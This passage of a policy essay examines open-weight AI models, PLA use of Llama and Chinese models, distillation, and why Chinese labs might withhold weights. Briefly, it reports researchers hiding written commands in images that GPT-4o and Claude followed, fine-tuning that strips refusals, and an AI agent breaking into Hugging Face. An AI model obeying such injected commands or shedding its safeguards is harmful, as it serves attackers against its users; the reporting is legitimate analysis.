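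Reuters reported that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. Cheung identifies one of these as Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that American university researchers built from the same Llama model. The 90% figure reflects Vicuna's reputation, but ChatBIT's researchers compared the two models using BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model trained on military text will use more of the expected words. When the researchers asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. The results suggest that military training data helps with military questions, but they don't show that ChatBIT is close to GPT-4.

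Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of Meta's models was unauthorised. Meta's terms forbid military and espionage uses, but the company could do little to enforce them once the weights were public. A Meta spokesperson also called the role of a "single, and outdated" model irrelevant because China was already investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. In the fuller statement in Fortune (2024), the spokesperson added that Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American companies, or faster.

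Neither Reuters nor Cheung found evidence that the PLA had deployed ChatBIT. Its developers did not specify whether it had entered service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities or computing power. The paper mentions strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions only as uses to explore in the future.

### Other military papers and tenders

Cheung found more military work on Llama from the same year. Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft manufacturer, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while separate learning programs made quick tactical adjustments. In one simulation, this combination raised the score for jamming strategy by about 25–31%. A group at NORINCO, a state arms manufacturer, worked with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on simulated forces for training exercises. Police researchers in Zhejiang province studied Llama for tasks such as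 summarising incidents. Chinese researchers complained that Llama's Chinese and its military knowledge were inadequate.

Most of the later evidence comes from procurement tenders in which military units ask for Chinese models. Reuters, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025), found a dozen PLA tenders that year for DeepSeek and one for Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of documents asking for DeepSeek tools over six months, though the PLA's purchasing site posts around 25,000 notices a day. The newest records come from a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. IANS summarises them in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

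| Date | Who | Model | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (paper) | Academy of Military Science | Llama 13B | Intelligence questions (ChatBIT) | Cheung |
| August 2024 (paper) | NORINCO | Llama 2 70B | Simulated forces | Cheung |
| October 2024 (paper) | AVIC | Llama 2 | Radar jamming | Cheung |
| October 2024 (tender) | PLA | Zhipu's GLM | Military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 (tender) | PLA unit in Anhui | DeepSeek and others | Cyberattack training | McFaul and Bresnick |
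| January 2026 (tender) | PLA | Qwen and DeepSeek | Command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 (request for comments) | PLA | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building agents offline | IANS |
| July 2026 (tender) | PLA | DeepSeek | Cyberattack training | IANS |

The table includes papers, which describe what researchers tried, and tenders, which describe what military buyers wanted. Neither proves that a system works, and the House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

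Tenders may also overstate how much military users prefer Chinese models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick reviewed thousands of AI-related PLA purchasing documents and found that many require domestic technology. A unit might therefore ask for DeepSeek even if it thought an American model was better. Cheung and Lau also found Chinese analysts who worry that open models expose the military to data leaks and to manipulation by an adversary, and these analysts would presumably worry more about a foreign model.

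A Chinese company's model can still be built on American weights. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research with Qwen-32B and a model it called "DeepSeek-70B". That January DeepSeek had published a 70-billion-parameter model, made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from its own R1. The laboratory probably meant this model, though McFaul and Bresnick do not identify the base model.

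### Borrowed weights, borrowed designs and distilled answers

Chinese researchers had been training American weights further since 2023, when one group added 20,000 Chinese entries to Llama's vocabulary and continued its training on Chinese text. Other developers borrowed only Llama's architecture, the structure of its calculations. Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI used it that year for Yi-34B, whose weights it trained from scratch, and was criticized for renaming some of the components. Baichuan, another start-up, and DeepSeek also followed Llama's general design in early models. Meta had described that design in a research paper, so a rule against publishing weights would not have kept it from these developers.

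By 2026, American developers were adapting Chinese models more than Chinese developers were adapting American ones. Chinese developers still wanted the answers of American companies' hosted models, mainly for distillation. According to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, DeepSeek used OpenAI's o1, rather than an open model, for inspiration and training. Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, reported that the NSA, FBI and CISA described Chinese distillation as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". The House committees say major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the answers.

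Chinese military researchers also distil US models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train domestic systems. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reports that members of one PLA unit distilled GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code almost as well. It also reports that researchers at the North University of China, which has its roots in the arms industry, distilled Claude to make a classifier that they proposed for monitoring social media.

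Chinese journals publish such work one or two years after the experiments, so these groups can now do at least what the papers show. Even so, Cheung judges that distillation of Western models is important to Chinese AI but not decisive. Most of the public-security work he found distilled Chinese models, though some of those may derive partly from American ones.

A release limit would not stop any of this, since the American models involved were hosted. Published weights do make distillation easier. The provider of a hosted model can hide its step-by-step reasoning, which Cheung calls the main prize, while someone who holds the weights can generate as much of it as their chips allow. A limit would prevent that, but distilling a published American model is only worthwhile when it is a better teacher than the Chinese models.

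### How much American weights have helped

Llama probably helped most in the first half of 2023, when Chinese laboratories had few domestic models to download. That July Baichuan published a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, 40% more than Meta used for the original Llama of that size. Alibaba released a 14-billion-parameter Qwen in September and a 72-billion-parameter one in November. The military researchers whose papers on Llama appeared in 2024 could therefore have chosen Chinese models of about the same size that were better at Chinese.

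The researchers may have started work before those models came out, or used the model most common in published research. Without Llama, the ChatBIT team might have lost a few months. The NORINCO group, whose paper came out nine months after the large Qwen, could have switched to it with little trouble.

By 2025 the case for choosing an American model was even weaker. DeepSeek's R1 was a strong Chinese model that was free to use, and a PLA unit that could run it on an isolated network had little reason to use an older Llama model that was worse at Chinese. Some American models may still have been better at particular tasks, but there is no sign in the tenders that the PLA sought them.

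American chips have probably helped the PLA more than American weights have. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's CSET, found evidence that the PLA uses Chinese models trained on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick, also at CSET, argue that slowing China's commercial laboratories would slow the PLA too, because those laboratories build the models it adopts. By the same reasoning, American weights would now help the PLA mainly by helping the laboratories. A strong enough American model would save them training compute, their scarcest resource. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% as much computing power as the United States.

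### The one-way flow after a Chinese closure

If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their best weights while American ones continued, Chinese users could take American weights and Americans would get no comparable weights in return. That imbalance alone would not justify an American limit, because the gain to Chinese users depends on what they can already get at home and could be very small.

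Military users would keep their access to Chinese models. The PLA already asks suppliers to install models on its own networks, and a Chinese laboratory could keep doing that under contract without releasing the weights publicly. Cheung and Wang list the army's wish to run models offline among Beijing's reasons for favouring open weights. A small academic team without a contract would be worse off. It might download American models, as the ChatBIT researchers did, although it could still use the newest Chinese models as hosted services.

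The subtraction used earlier for public access also works for a single user. The user's gain is the lag of the best model they can already get minus the lag of the American release. If the result is negative, they gain nothing. In the earlier example, Kimi K3.1 Pro is the last strong Chinese model to be published, and by November 2027 it is 429 days behind the closed frontier. Suppose the Chinese laboratories' unpublished models stay 93 days behind, the same lag Kimi K3.1 Pro had in early December 2026.

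| User | Best existing option | Gain from a US model 175 days behind | Gain from a US model 30 days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal who depends on downloads | 429 days behind | 254 days | 399 days |
| PLA unit with a laboratory contract | 93 days behind | None | 63 days |

Amazon's Ergo corresponds to the 175-day column, so a model like it would not help the PLA unit. An American open-weight release would help the unit only if the model were less than about three months behind the best closed ones.

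The 93-day figure could be wrong. Liang also told his investors that the shortage of computing power put China two years behind. If he is right, the PLA unit would gain about 18 months from a model like Ergo. But published test scores suggest a lag of months, and Liang had a reason to stress the shortage to people whose money might relieve it. The lag also varies by skill. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put Chinese models four to seven months behind in hacking, which several of the tenders concern. An American release three months behind the frontier would therefore put PLA hackers one to four months ahead of where Chinese models would leave them.

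Closure would make it harder to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. American testers could still examine Chinese models that foreigners can use through a hosted service, but if Beijing kept the best ones for domestic users, US officials would have to guess how far ahead an American release was. A suspicion that Chinese laboratories had fallen behind would be a better argument for a limit than the fact that the exchange is one-sided, but it would still be weak grounds for a rule that binds every American developer.

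US open weights can also help the Chinese military even if they are no better than its own models, because its researchers study how to attack American models. Cheung describes one group, with members from the PLA, that distilled several models into a stand-in for a closed system and then built tools to attack the stand-in. Another group, at a university with military ties, hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships and reported that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed them. Attackers who have a model's weights can test attacks privately on an exact copy until one works. Publishing the weights of a model that American forces or power companies relied on would therefore make it easier to attack, however good China's own models were. But a release limit would be a broader remedy than necessary, because those users could choose models whose weights had not been published.

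*Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out that checking each customer's identity would destroy open access. A rule meant for the Chinese military would therefore take the model away from everyone else as well. Going by the 93-day figure, such a rule would need to cover only models within about three months of the closed frontier, and no American open-weight model was that close in December 2026. A rule meant for criminals would also have to cover much less capable models.

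## What Chinese withholding would be evidence of

If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing weights, American officials would want to know why. A laboratory might have found that its new model could help someone make a pathogen, which would be a reason to worry about American models of similar strength. It might instead have decided that it could earn more by selling access. Since the laboratory would withhold the weights in either case, officials would have to infer its motive from other evidence, especially who could still use the model.

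### Securitization and danger

A government can treat AI models as a matter of national security without having found that any model is dangerous. Political scientists call this securitization, and the standard source for the term is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In their account, someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state or its economy, and argues that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics. The issue is securitized only if the relevant audience accepts the argument.

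Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set aside whether the threat is real, because they want to explain how an issue comes to be handled as a security issue. A finding that a model is dangerous, by contrast, is a claim about what the model can do, which tests can support or refute. GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits in Anthropic's tests, yet Z.ai published it and Beijing did not stop the release, so a model can be dangerous in some respects without anyone securitizing it. Solar manufacturing is closer to the opposite case. Although a polysilicon production line is valuable, nobody can use it to break into computers. The October draft would still control twelve solar technologies, and the commerce ministry's spokesperson told 央视新闻 that their growing use in aerospace and defence had made exporting them a national security risk.

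By the strict definition, the October draft isn't securitization either. The ministries asked for public comments and proposed licences, and the spokesperson called the revision routine. Some of the ideas officials discussed in July would come closer. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary of Reuters reporting, lists limits on funding for AI start-ups alongside the proposal to make leaks of model technology a national security offence.

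The distinction is harder to see in translation because, as Webster points out, Mandarin generally uses the same word, *anquan* (安全), for safety and security. If a ministry said it had stopped a release for the sake of *anquan*, it could mean that the model might cause accidents, that foreigners might copy it, or both.

### Why someone might withhold a model

The most ordinary motive for withholding is revenue. Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, notes in DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that rising training costs make proprietary models more tempting. The temptation varies by company. Webster thinks revenue best explains why Alibaba sold the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its API, since Alibaba has a large cloud business with servers to run the model and other services to sell. A start-up with few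 chips can struggle to serve its users while it trains its next model, and publishing the weights lets other companies do some of the serving. Publishing also helps with trust. In the interview that Cheung and Wang quote, Li Zixuan of Z.ai said Americans "just don't accept your API" if it comes from a Chinese company. Moonshot, and later Alibaba, took a middle course by publishing weights while seeking a share of the revenue from outside companies that host their models.

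A company or a government might also want to prevent copying. On Trivium's podcast in July, Polk and Schaefer discussed the commerce ministry's talks with AI companies, and Schaefer traced the ministry's interest to Meta's attempt to buy Manus. By his account, Chinese regulators had rarely needed to think about losing advanced technology to foreigners, and now they wondered what a foreign company could learn from a model it had downloaded. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises a report that the talks covered limits on foreign downloads of weights and on sending training data overseas. Under those limits, foreign customers would have kept their access to the hosted models.

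A government could go further and treat its best models as strategic assets, to be traded or withheld like rare earths. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) describes a study in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that proposed a method for choosing which technologies to restrict and covered 63 sectors. Researchers' proposals are not government policy, but China now leads in some fields and may want the kind of controls the United States has used against it. If Beijing withheld models in retaliation for American chip controls, it would probably do so soon after an American measure and might relent as part of a deal. Withholding weights is a poor way to retaliate because nobody can publish them to everyone except Americans. A hosted service can block one country, so a cut-off that affected only American customers would point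 strongly to retaliation.

Finally, a laboratory or regulator might judge the model too dangerous to publish. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told the South China Morning Post that China "may make the same calculation as the US" as open models approach the hacking and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos (Shen, 2026). A laboratory could also decide this under its own rules, as DeepSeek's policy now allows.

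Some Chinese models might stay closed without anyone deciding to withhold them. Schaefer warned that the commerce ministry has a poor record of granting export approvals quickly, even for rare earth sales that every party wanted to complete. When China began reviewing data exports, approvals stalled because officials had no good definition of safe data and nobody wanted to be responsible for letting a major risk through. Approvals for model weights could be delayed in the same way. The ministry has since promised automatic licences for open releases, which would resolve much of this concern if it keeps the promise. If it doesn't, outsiders could easily mistake a backlog for a finding that the models are dangerous.

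### Weighing the explanations with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to update these explanations when evidence comes in. An observer starts with a prior, which is the probability of each explanation before seeing the evidence, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to one:

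> **New probability** = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood for all explanations)

The example below groups decisions to withhold a model by their main motive, since a real decision could have several. Commercial motives include revenue and a company's own fear of being copied. State security motives include the government's fear of losing technology, its control of strategic assets, and retaliation. The third motive is danger, where a laboratory or regulator judged the model's abilities too harmful to release.

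Suppose the Chinese frontier has closed, and an observer's priors for the reason are 50% commercial, 35% state security and 15% danger. These numbers are illustrative. The observer then looks at what foreign customers can still use.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood if only weights are withheld | New probability | Likelihood if foreign hosted access also ends | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
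| Commercial | 50% | 0.8 | 65% | 0.05 | 10% |
| State security | 35% | 0.5 | 28% | 0.4 | 55% |
| Danger | 15% | 0.3 | 7% | 0.6 | 35% |

If only the weights are withheld, the product for danger is 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. The three products add up to 0.62, so the probability that danger is the explanation is 0.045 ÷ 0.62, or about 7%. If foreign customers also lose the hosted service, the products add up to 0.255 and that probability rises to 35%.

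The likelihoods reflect what each motive would lead someone to do. A company that withholds weights to earn money wants foreign customers, so it would almost never cut them off. A government that fears copying might keep foreign access or end it. The plan reported in July would have stopped downloads but kept hosted access. Because distillation works through hosted access, a stricter government might end that too. A laboratory worried about danger could keep a monitored service running and ban suspicious users, but it might not offer the model abroad at all if the danger were severe enough. The likelihoods for each explanation add up to less than one because other arrangements are possible, such as a service only for approved foreign customers.

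Closure alone does not help distinguish between the explanations here, because the priors already assume that it has happened. The evidence comes from who loses which kind of access. Danger becomes about half as likely an explanation as before if weights are withheld but hosted access stays open, and more than twice as likely if all access is cut off.

The priors matter a great deal, however. The next table keeps the same likelihoods and changes only the observer's priors. The first observer starts at 60% commercial and 35% state security, and the last starts at 30% for each.

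| Prior for danger | If only weights are withheld | If foreign hosted access also ends |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 15% |
| 15% | 7% | 35% |
| 40% | 24% | 64% |

All three observers revise their views in the same direction but still disagree afterward. An official who thought danger unlikely would have little reason to change policy even after a full cut-off.

A full cut-off is also much better evidence against commercial reasons than for danger over state security, because it is only one and a half times as likely under danger (0.6) as under state security (0.4). To tell those two apart, an American official should look at access inside China. A criminal in Shenzhen could use a dangerous hacking model as easily as one in Moscow, so a regulator worried about misuse would restrict ordinary Chinese users too, just as Anthropic's limits on Mythos kept it from ordinary Americans. A government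 guarding a strategic asset would instead want its own companies to use the model widely.

Suppose that, after a full foreign cut-off, the chance that ordinary Chinese users also lose access is 10% if the motive is commercial, 20% if it is state security and 70% if it is danger. If they lose access, the probability that the motive is danger rises from 35% to about 67%. If they keep it, that probability falls to about 17%, and the probability of state security rises to about 69%. On these numbers, an official would learn more from whether Chinese users still have access than from a ministry's explanation.

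Public statements deserve less weight because a company that wanted API revenue could cite safety, and so could a ministry that wanted to protect technology. Test results are harder to fake, particularly if outside testers can repeat them. If a laboratory published the evaluation that led it to withhold a model, in enough detail for others to check, it could outweigh everything in the tables.

### What Xi's speech shows

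China's frontier had not closed by December 2026, but earlier statements and rules bear on which priors and likelihoods are reasonable.

Xi Jinping addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), lists four observations. Xi first called for openness, open source and sharing. He then said that AI must be "secure and controllable" and always under human control, with laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent misuse. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is close to a complaint that others, presumably the United States, treat too much of AI as a security matter. The remaining points concerned cultural diversity and global governance.

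Chinese leaders often list principles by importance, so Schaefer reads the order as a sign of priorities and concludes that China does not intend to give up open source. Webster is more cautious, because the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan that predates large language models, and Xi's pairing of openness with control repeats an old formula in which development and security each depend on the other. Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

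Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. Nine days earlier, in a speech to scientists, Xi had described AI as an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) called this an escalation. But Arcesati could not tell whether the talk of export controls came from concern about AI systems behaving unpredictably or from fear of losing know-how.

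A leader worried about dangerous models would probably give a speech like this one, but so would a leader who mainly wanted to keep technology under Chinese control. If the speech is about equally likely under either motive, it should barely change the odds between them. The speech does make it a little more plausible that Beijing would one day act on concern about dangerous models, and an observer who had given that motive a 5% chance might raise the figure somewhat. It does not show the reason for any particular restriction.

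### The security case for openness

Cheung and Wang argue that, for now, China's own idea of security favours open weights, although an American reader might expect a security-minded Chinese government to close its models.

Their account includes the point about sovereignty that Gu Lingyun made at the court roundtable. Unlike a foreign closed model, a domestic one would keep a ministry's data in China and allow oversight, but the provider could still cut the ministry off. Holding the weights removes that risk and lets the ministry test the model on classified data.

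Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek estimates it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and Chinese engineers can narrow that gap by adapting their chips and software to a model whose weights they hold. Cheung and Wang put 2025 spending on AI at $350 billion or more for America's four biggest technology firms and at less than $40 billion for the comparable Chinese firms. China therefore gains more from improvements that developers elsewhere make for free. USCC also credits the open approach with helping Chinese laboratories stay near the frontier despite their shortage of chips.

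The remaining benefit is influence. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city, and access to Chinese models is a large part of what China can offer them. Cheung and Wang quote the legal scholar Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too, and calls this "using technology to carry rules".

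Not all of these arguments require public release. A laboratory could deliver weights privately to banks, the army and Huawei, which would secure offline use and help the chipmakers. Only the free improvements by outside developers and the influence abroad depend on public release. If Beijing came to value those less, or thought it could keep them with smaller models, the same concern for security could lead it to close the frontier. So an observer should not assume that treating AI as a security matter leads to closure in China, or that the present security case for openness will last.

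### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster notes that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but did not. Officials must have found the risks acceptable, and Webster offers several hypotheses about why, drawn from conversations with Chinese and foreign experts.

Webster doubts that dissidents' use of open models would trigger a clampdown, although a common guess is that the models will eventually help them threaten Communist Party rule. Chinese internet platforms verify users' identities and monitor them closely, so anyone who used a model to organise people on a large scale would probably leave a trail. The most capable models can also need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Discontent widespread enough to overwhelm the state's controls would threaten the Party with or without AI.

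Cyberattacks are a more likely trigger. A model as good at hacking as Mythos could help criminals attack Chinese systems, and an attack that investigators traced to a Chinese model would damage the country's reputation. Webster compares the possible recriminations to those over Covid. But China already considers itself vulnerable to hacking by the United States and others, and a new model would mostly change the form of that vulnerability. For the model to add to the threat, it would also have to reach someone who has the skill, computing power and motive to attack China but can't already do so with existing tools. Webster is unsure any such group exists.

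The risk of biological and chemical weapons could lead Beijing to reassess open releases suddenly, perhaps after a laboratory demonstration that a model can help design a pathogen. But instead of ending open releases, Beijing could require developers to remove dangerous material from training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests. It already regulates several stages of model development. Whether those measures would be enough is disputed, but Chinese officials might decide that they were.

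The last hypothesis is that officials are relying on American laboratories to discover dangers first. If Chinese models are about six months behind, an American laboratory should encounter any unexpected danger before a Chinese one does, which would give Beijing time to block a coming release. This makes sense only for dangers that Beijing learns about in time. An American laboratory could keep a dangerous capability secret, or a model could turn out to be dangerous after its weights are already public.

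Webster's account implies that a closure driven by danger would probably follow an incident or a striking test result. A closure that came soon after a trade dispute, or while a company's cloud revenue was growing, would need a different explanation. Timing is still imperfect evidence, because a shocking incident could lead to restrictions that went well beyond the danger. Schaefer worries that a major breach might make both governments lock everything down, and that China might talk itself into "over-securitization" even without one. As an example of over-securitization, Schaefer cites Beijing's slowness to let companies buy Nvidia chips after Washington had allowed the sales, even though AI companies were desperate for them.

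### The October draft as a test

The ministries' October proposals are the most concrete evidence of official thinking, and they show several motives. The proposed ban on exporting technology for AI-generated malicious code fits the danger explanation well. The spokesperson warned that such technology could harm national security and humanity's common security if non-state groups obtained it.

The tests of size, compute and global ranking fit the strategic-asset explanation better. They pick out models that were expensive to build or that compete well, and a model can be both without being harmful. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) praised Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 in July as a way to bring advanced AI to poorer countries. Both exceed the size at which the draft would require a licence. If the ministries had chosen that size because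 larger models were dangerous, it would be strange for the state news agency to have praised these two eleven weeks earlier.

The spokesperson promised easier exports for members of the new Shanghai organisation that need technology for joint capacity-building. This suggests a strategic motive more than a safety one, because a hacking tool is no safer when its user lives in a member country. The spokesperson also said the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. This points the same way but is more ambiguous, because a model that everyone can match has little strategic value and also adds little risk.

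The draft's lenient treatment of hosted access and open releases is evidence against a general finding of danger, at least for the models that existed in October. An observer who started with the priors in the example might therefore lower the probability of danger if a closure came under these rules, unless officials invoked the ban on malicious-code technology. That ban is the part of the draft to watch, because a decision under it would have to be based on what the model can do.

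The ministry said the revision is not aimed at any country, Yicai Global reported. A government that planned to retaliate would have reason to say the same, so the denial is weak evidence. But the absence of any special rule for the United States is some evidence that the revision is not retaliation.

### What each explanation would mean for US policy

China's motive for withholding weights matters because it affects how dangerous an official should think the models are and how long the closure is likely to last. The motive would not affect how much an American limit could withhold, because the last open Chinese weights would become outdated just as fast whether China had stopped releases for commercial or security reasons.

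**If the reason was danger,** the case for limits would be stronger, especially for American open-weight models about as capable as the withheld Chinese one. It would be only a little stronger for the best American models, which are months ahead and which American and British testers can examine directly. Officials should also ask what the danger was, because a Chinese finding about pathogens would be a reason to test American models for the same ability, and perhaps to filter it out, but not to hold back every large model. Shared concern might make cooperation easier. AsiaOne reported that in September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, so American officials could ask for the test results through them.

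**If the reason was state security,** the models themselves would look about as dangerous as before, but competition between the two governments could become worse. Beijing might direct computing power to its favoured laboratories and show outsiders less of their work. American officials, unable to measure Chinese progress, might assume the worst and hurry their own developers. Some in Washington could also cite the closure as evidence that model weights are weapons, although Beijing had made no such finding. An American limit would still keep more AI capability from criminals than it does now, and officials should defend it on that ground, not cite Beijing's decision as proof of danger. They would also have to consider whether Beijing would see the limit as an escalation of the competition.

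If Chinese labs withheld their weights for commercial reasons, people would have fewer strong models to download, but officials would have learned nothing about how dangerous the models are. A US limit could then be more effective, though it would still need its own evidence that the American models were harmful. The closure might also be short, since Alibaba has reversed itself before, and a slow American rule might take effect after Chinese labs had resumed releasing weights.

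An official will usually be unsure which explanation is right. With the example's numbers, the probability of danger after a closure that left foreign hosted access in place would be 7%. If the danger were a pandemic, that could still justify urgent testing, which costs little compared with the harm it might prevent, but it would be a weak reason for a lasting ban.

### Why continued openness does not prove safety

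Beijing's willingness to let companies publish their models doesn't show that the models are safe, because officials weigh the risks against large benefits. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) sees dependence as one of those benefits, since China gives the weights away and sells the technology around them, as it did with telecom equipment. A government might accept a risk for such benefits that it would otherwise refuse.

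Beijing is also mainly judging the risk to China. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten Chinese national security with them and the United States already has better ones. Even if that is true, a ransomware gang could do harm without threatening the Chinese state. If it attacked only American hospitals, Beijing might give the damage little weight unless people blamed China.

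A government can also leave models alone because it lacks a suitable tool. The US left open-weight models out of its own testing framework in August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says the framework relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, and quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying it "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. Open models were excluded because of how the framework worked, not because they were found to be harmless.

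An open release should reassure anyone only a little. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a new Chinese model could seriously help criminals abroad. If Beijing would allow the release of 70% of such models and 95% of harmless ones, then by Bayes' rule the official should lower that estimate to 24% once the model is published. Publication would be strongly reassuring only if Beijing blocked nearly every model that was dangerous to foreigners, and the record does not support that. Moonshot published Kimi K3 even though the model's safeguards had already failed in the British and American tests.

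## Reasons for and against limits that do not depend on China

If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their best weights, critics of US limits could no longer say that criminals would download a Chinese model instead. Supporters of limits would still have to show that American models are dangerous enough to hold back, and that the harm prevented would outweigh the benefits lost.

A rough calculation shows how much closure changes. Suppose an official can require a test that delays publication by *m* months. There is a probability *p* that the published model would cause serious harm of size *H*, and a probability *d* that the test would catch the danger and stop the release. Public weights bring a benefit of *B* a month, and the rule has a fixed cost of *C*. Finally, *a* is the share of the harm and benefit that depends on this release. It is zero if an equally good model is already free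 and one if nothing comparable exists. The test is worth requiring if:

> ***a* × (*p* × *d* × *H* − *m* × *B*) > *C***

Chinese closure raises *a*. When *a* is close to zero, so is the left side, and no test is worthwhile. As *a* rises, the result depends on the sign of the part in brackets. If it is positive, closure can make a useless rule worthwhile. If it is negative, closure makes the rule worse, because the public loses more by waiting.

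With invented figures of 5% for *p*, 60% for *d* and two months for *m*, the bracket is positive only if the harm exceeds about 67 months of the model's benefit. A ban would also stop the dangers that a test misses, but it would lose the benefit for as long as the model stayed useful. If the model stayed useful for a year, the harm would have to exceed 240 months of benefit to justify a ban. The calculation assumes that harm and benefit grow in proportion, which fails if a release gives criminals the one ability they lacked. An official would need evidence that a release would do this, and Chinese closure doesn't provide any.

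### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer cannot recall published weights, so testing before release matters more for open models than for hosted ones. Developers can also improve a hosted service's protections after launch. OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some attempts still succeeded, so hosting reduces the risk without eliminating it. OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky more closely and applies stricter limits to them. Someone who keeps trying may lose their account, but a developer cannot cut off someone who has downloaded the weights.

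Refusals trained into a model's weights offer little protection after the weights are published. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) concluded from earlier research that a fairly small amount of further training consistently undid existing safeguards, including those designed to resist tampering. Officials should therefore judge an open-weight model by what it can do without its refusals.

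### The December 2026 network test

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The testers then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results for Zero Energy, the hardest of them. It has stronger security controls, and the testers did not plant a way in, so a model has to find its own.

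GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

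The models had some advantages, since no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave them a head start. A company with alert staff might notice an intruder within five hours, though the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

The testers had also switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the result overstates what a customer could do with OpenAI's public service. That condition roughly matches downloaded weights, since nobody would monitor the user, who could also remove the refusals. The test is therefore a reasonable guide to what weights at that level could do for a criminal who had the hardware to run them and an unmonitored target.

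Neither GPT-6 model has public weights, but downloadable models may reach that level soon. Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, and its weights were public less than four months after the institute reported Mythos Preview's success. If Zero Energy followed the same pattern, a downloadable model would finish it in the spring of 2027. This forecast rests on a single precedent, and one success in ten is far from reliable. But if Chinese laboratories stopped releasing weights before then, the first downloadable model of that strength might well be American, and a US limit could delay it.

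The delay would help only if defenders used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### The novice biology trial

The evidence on biology is less alarming but older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of the participants, 77 had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet but no AI.

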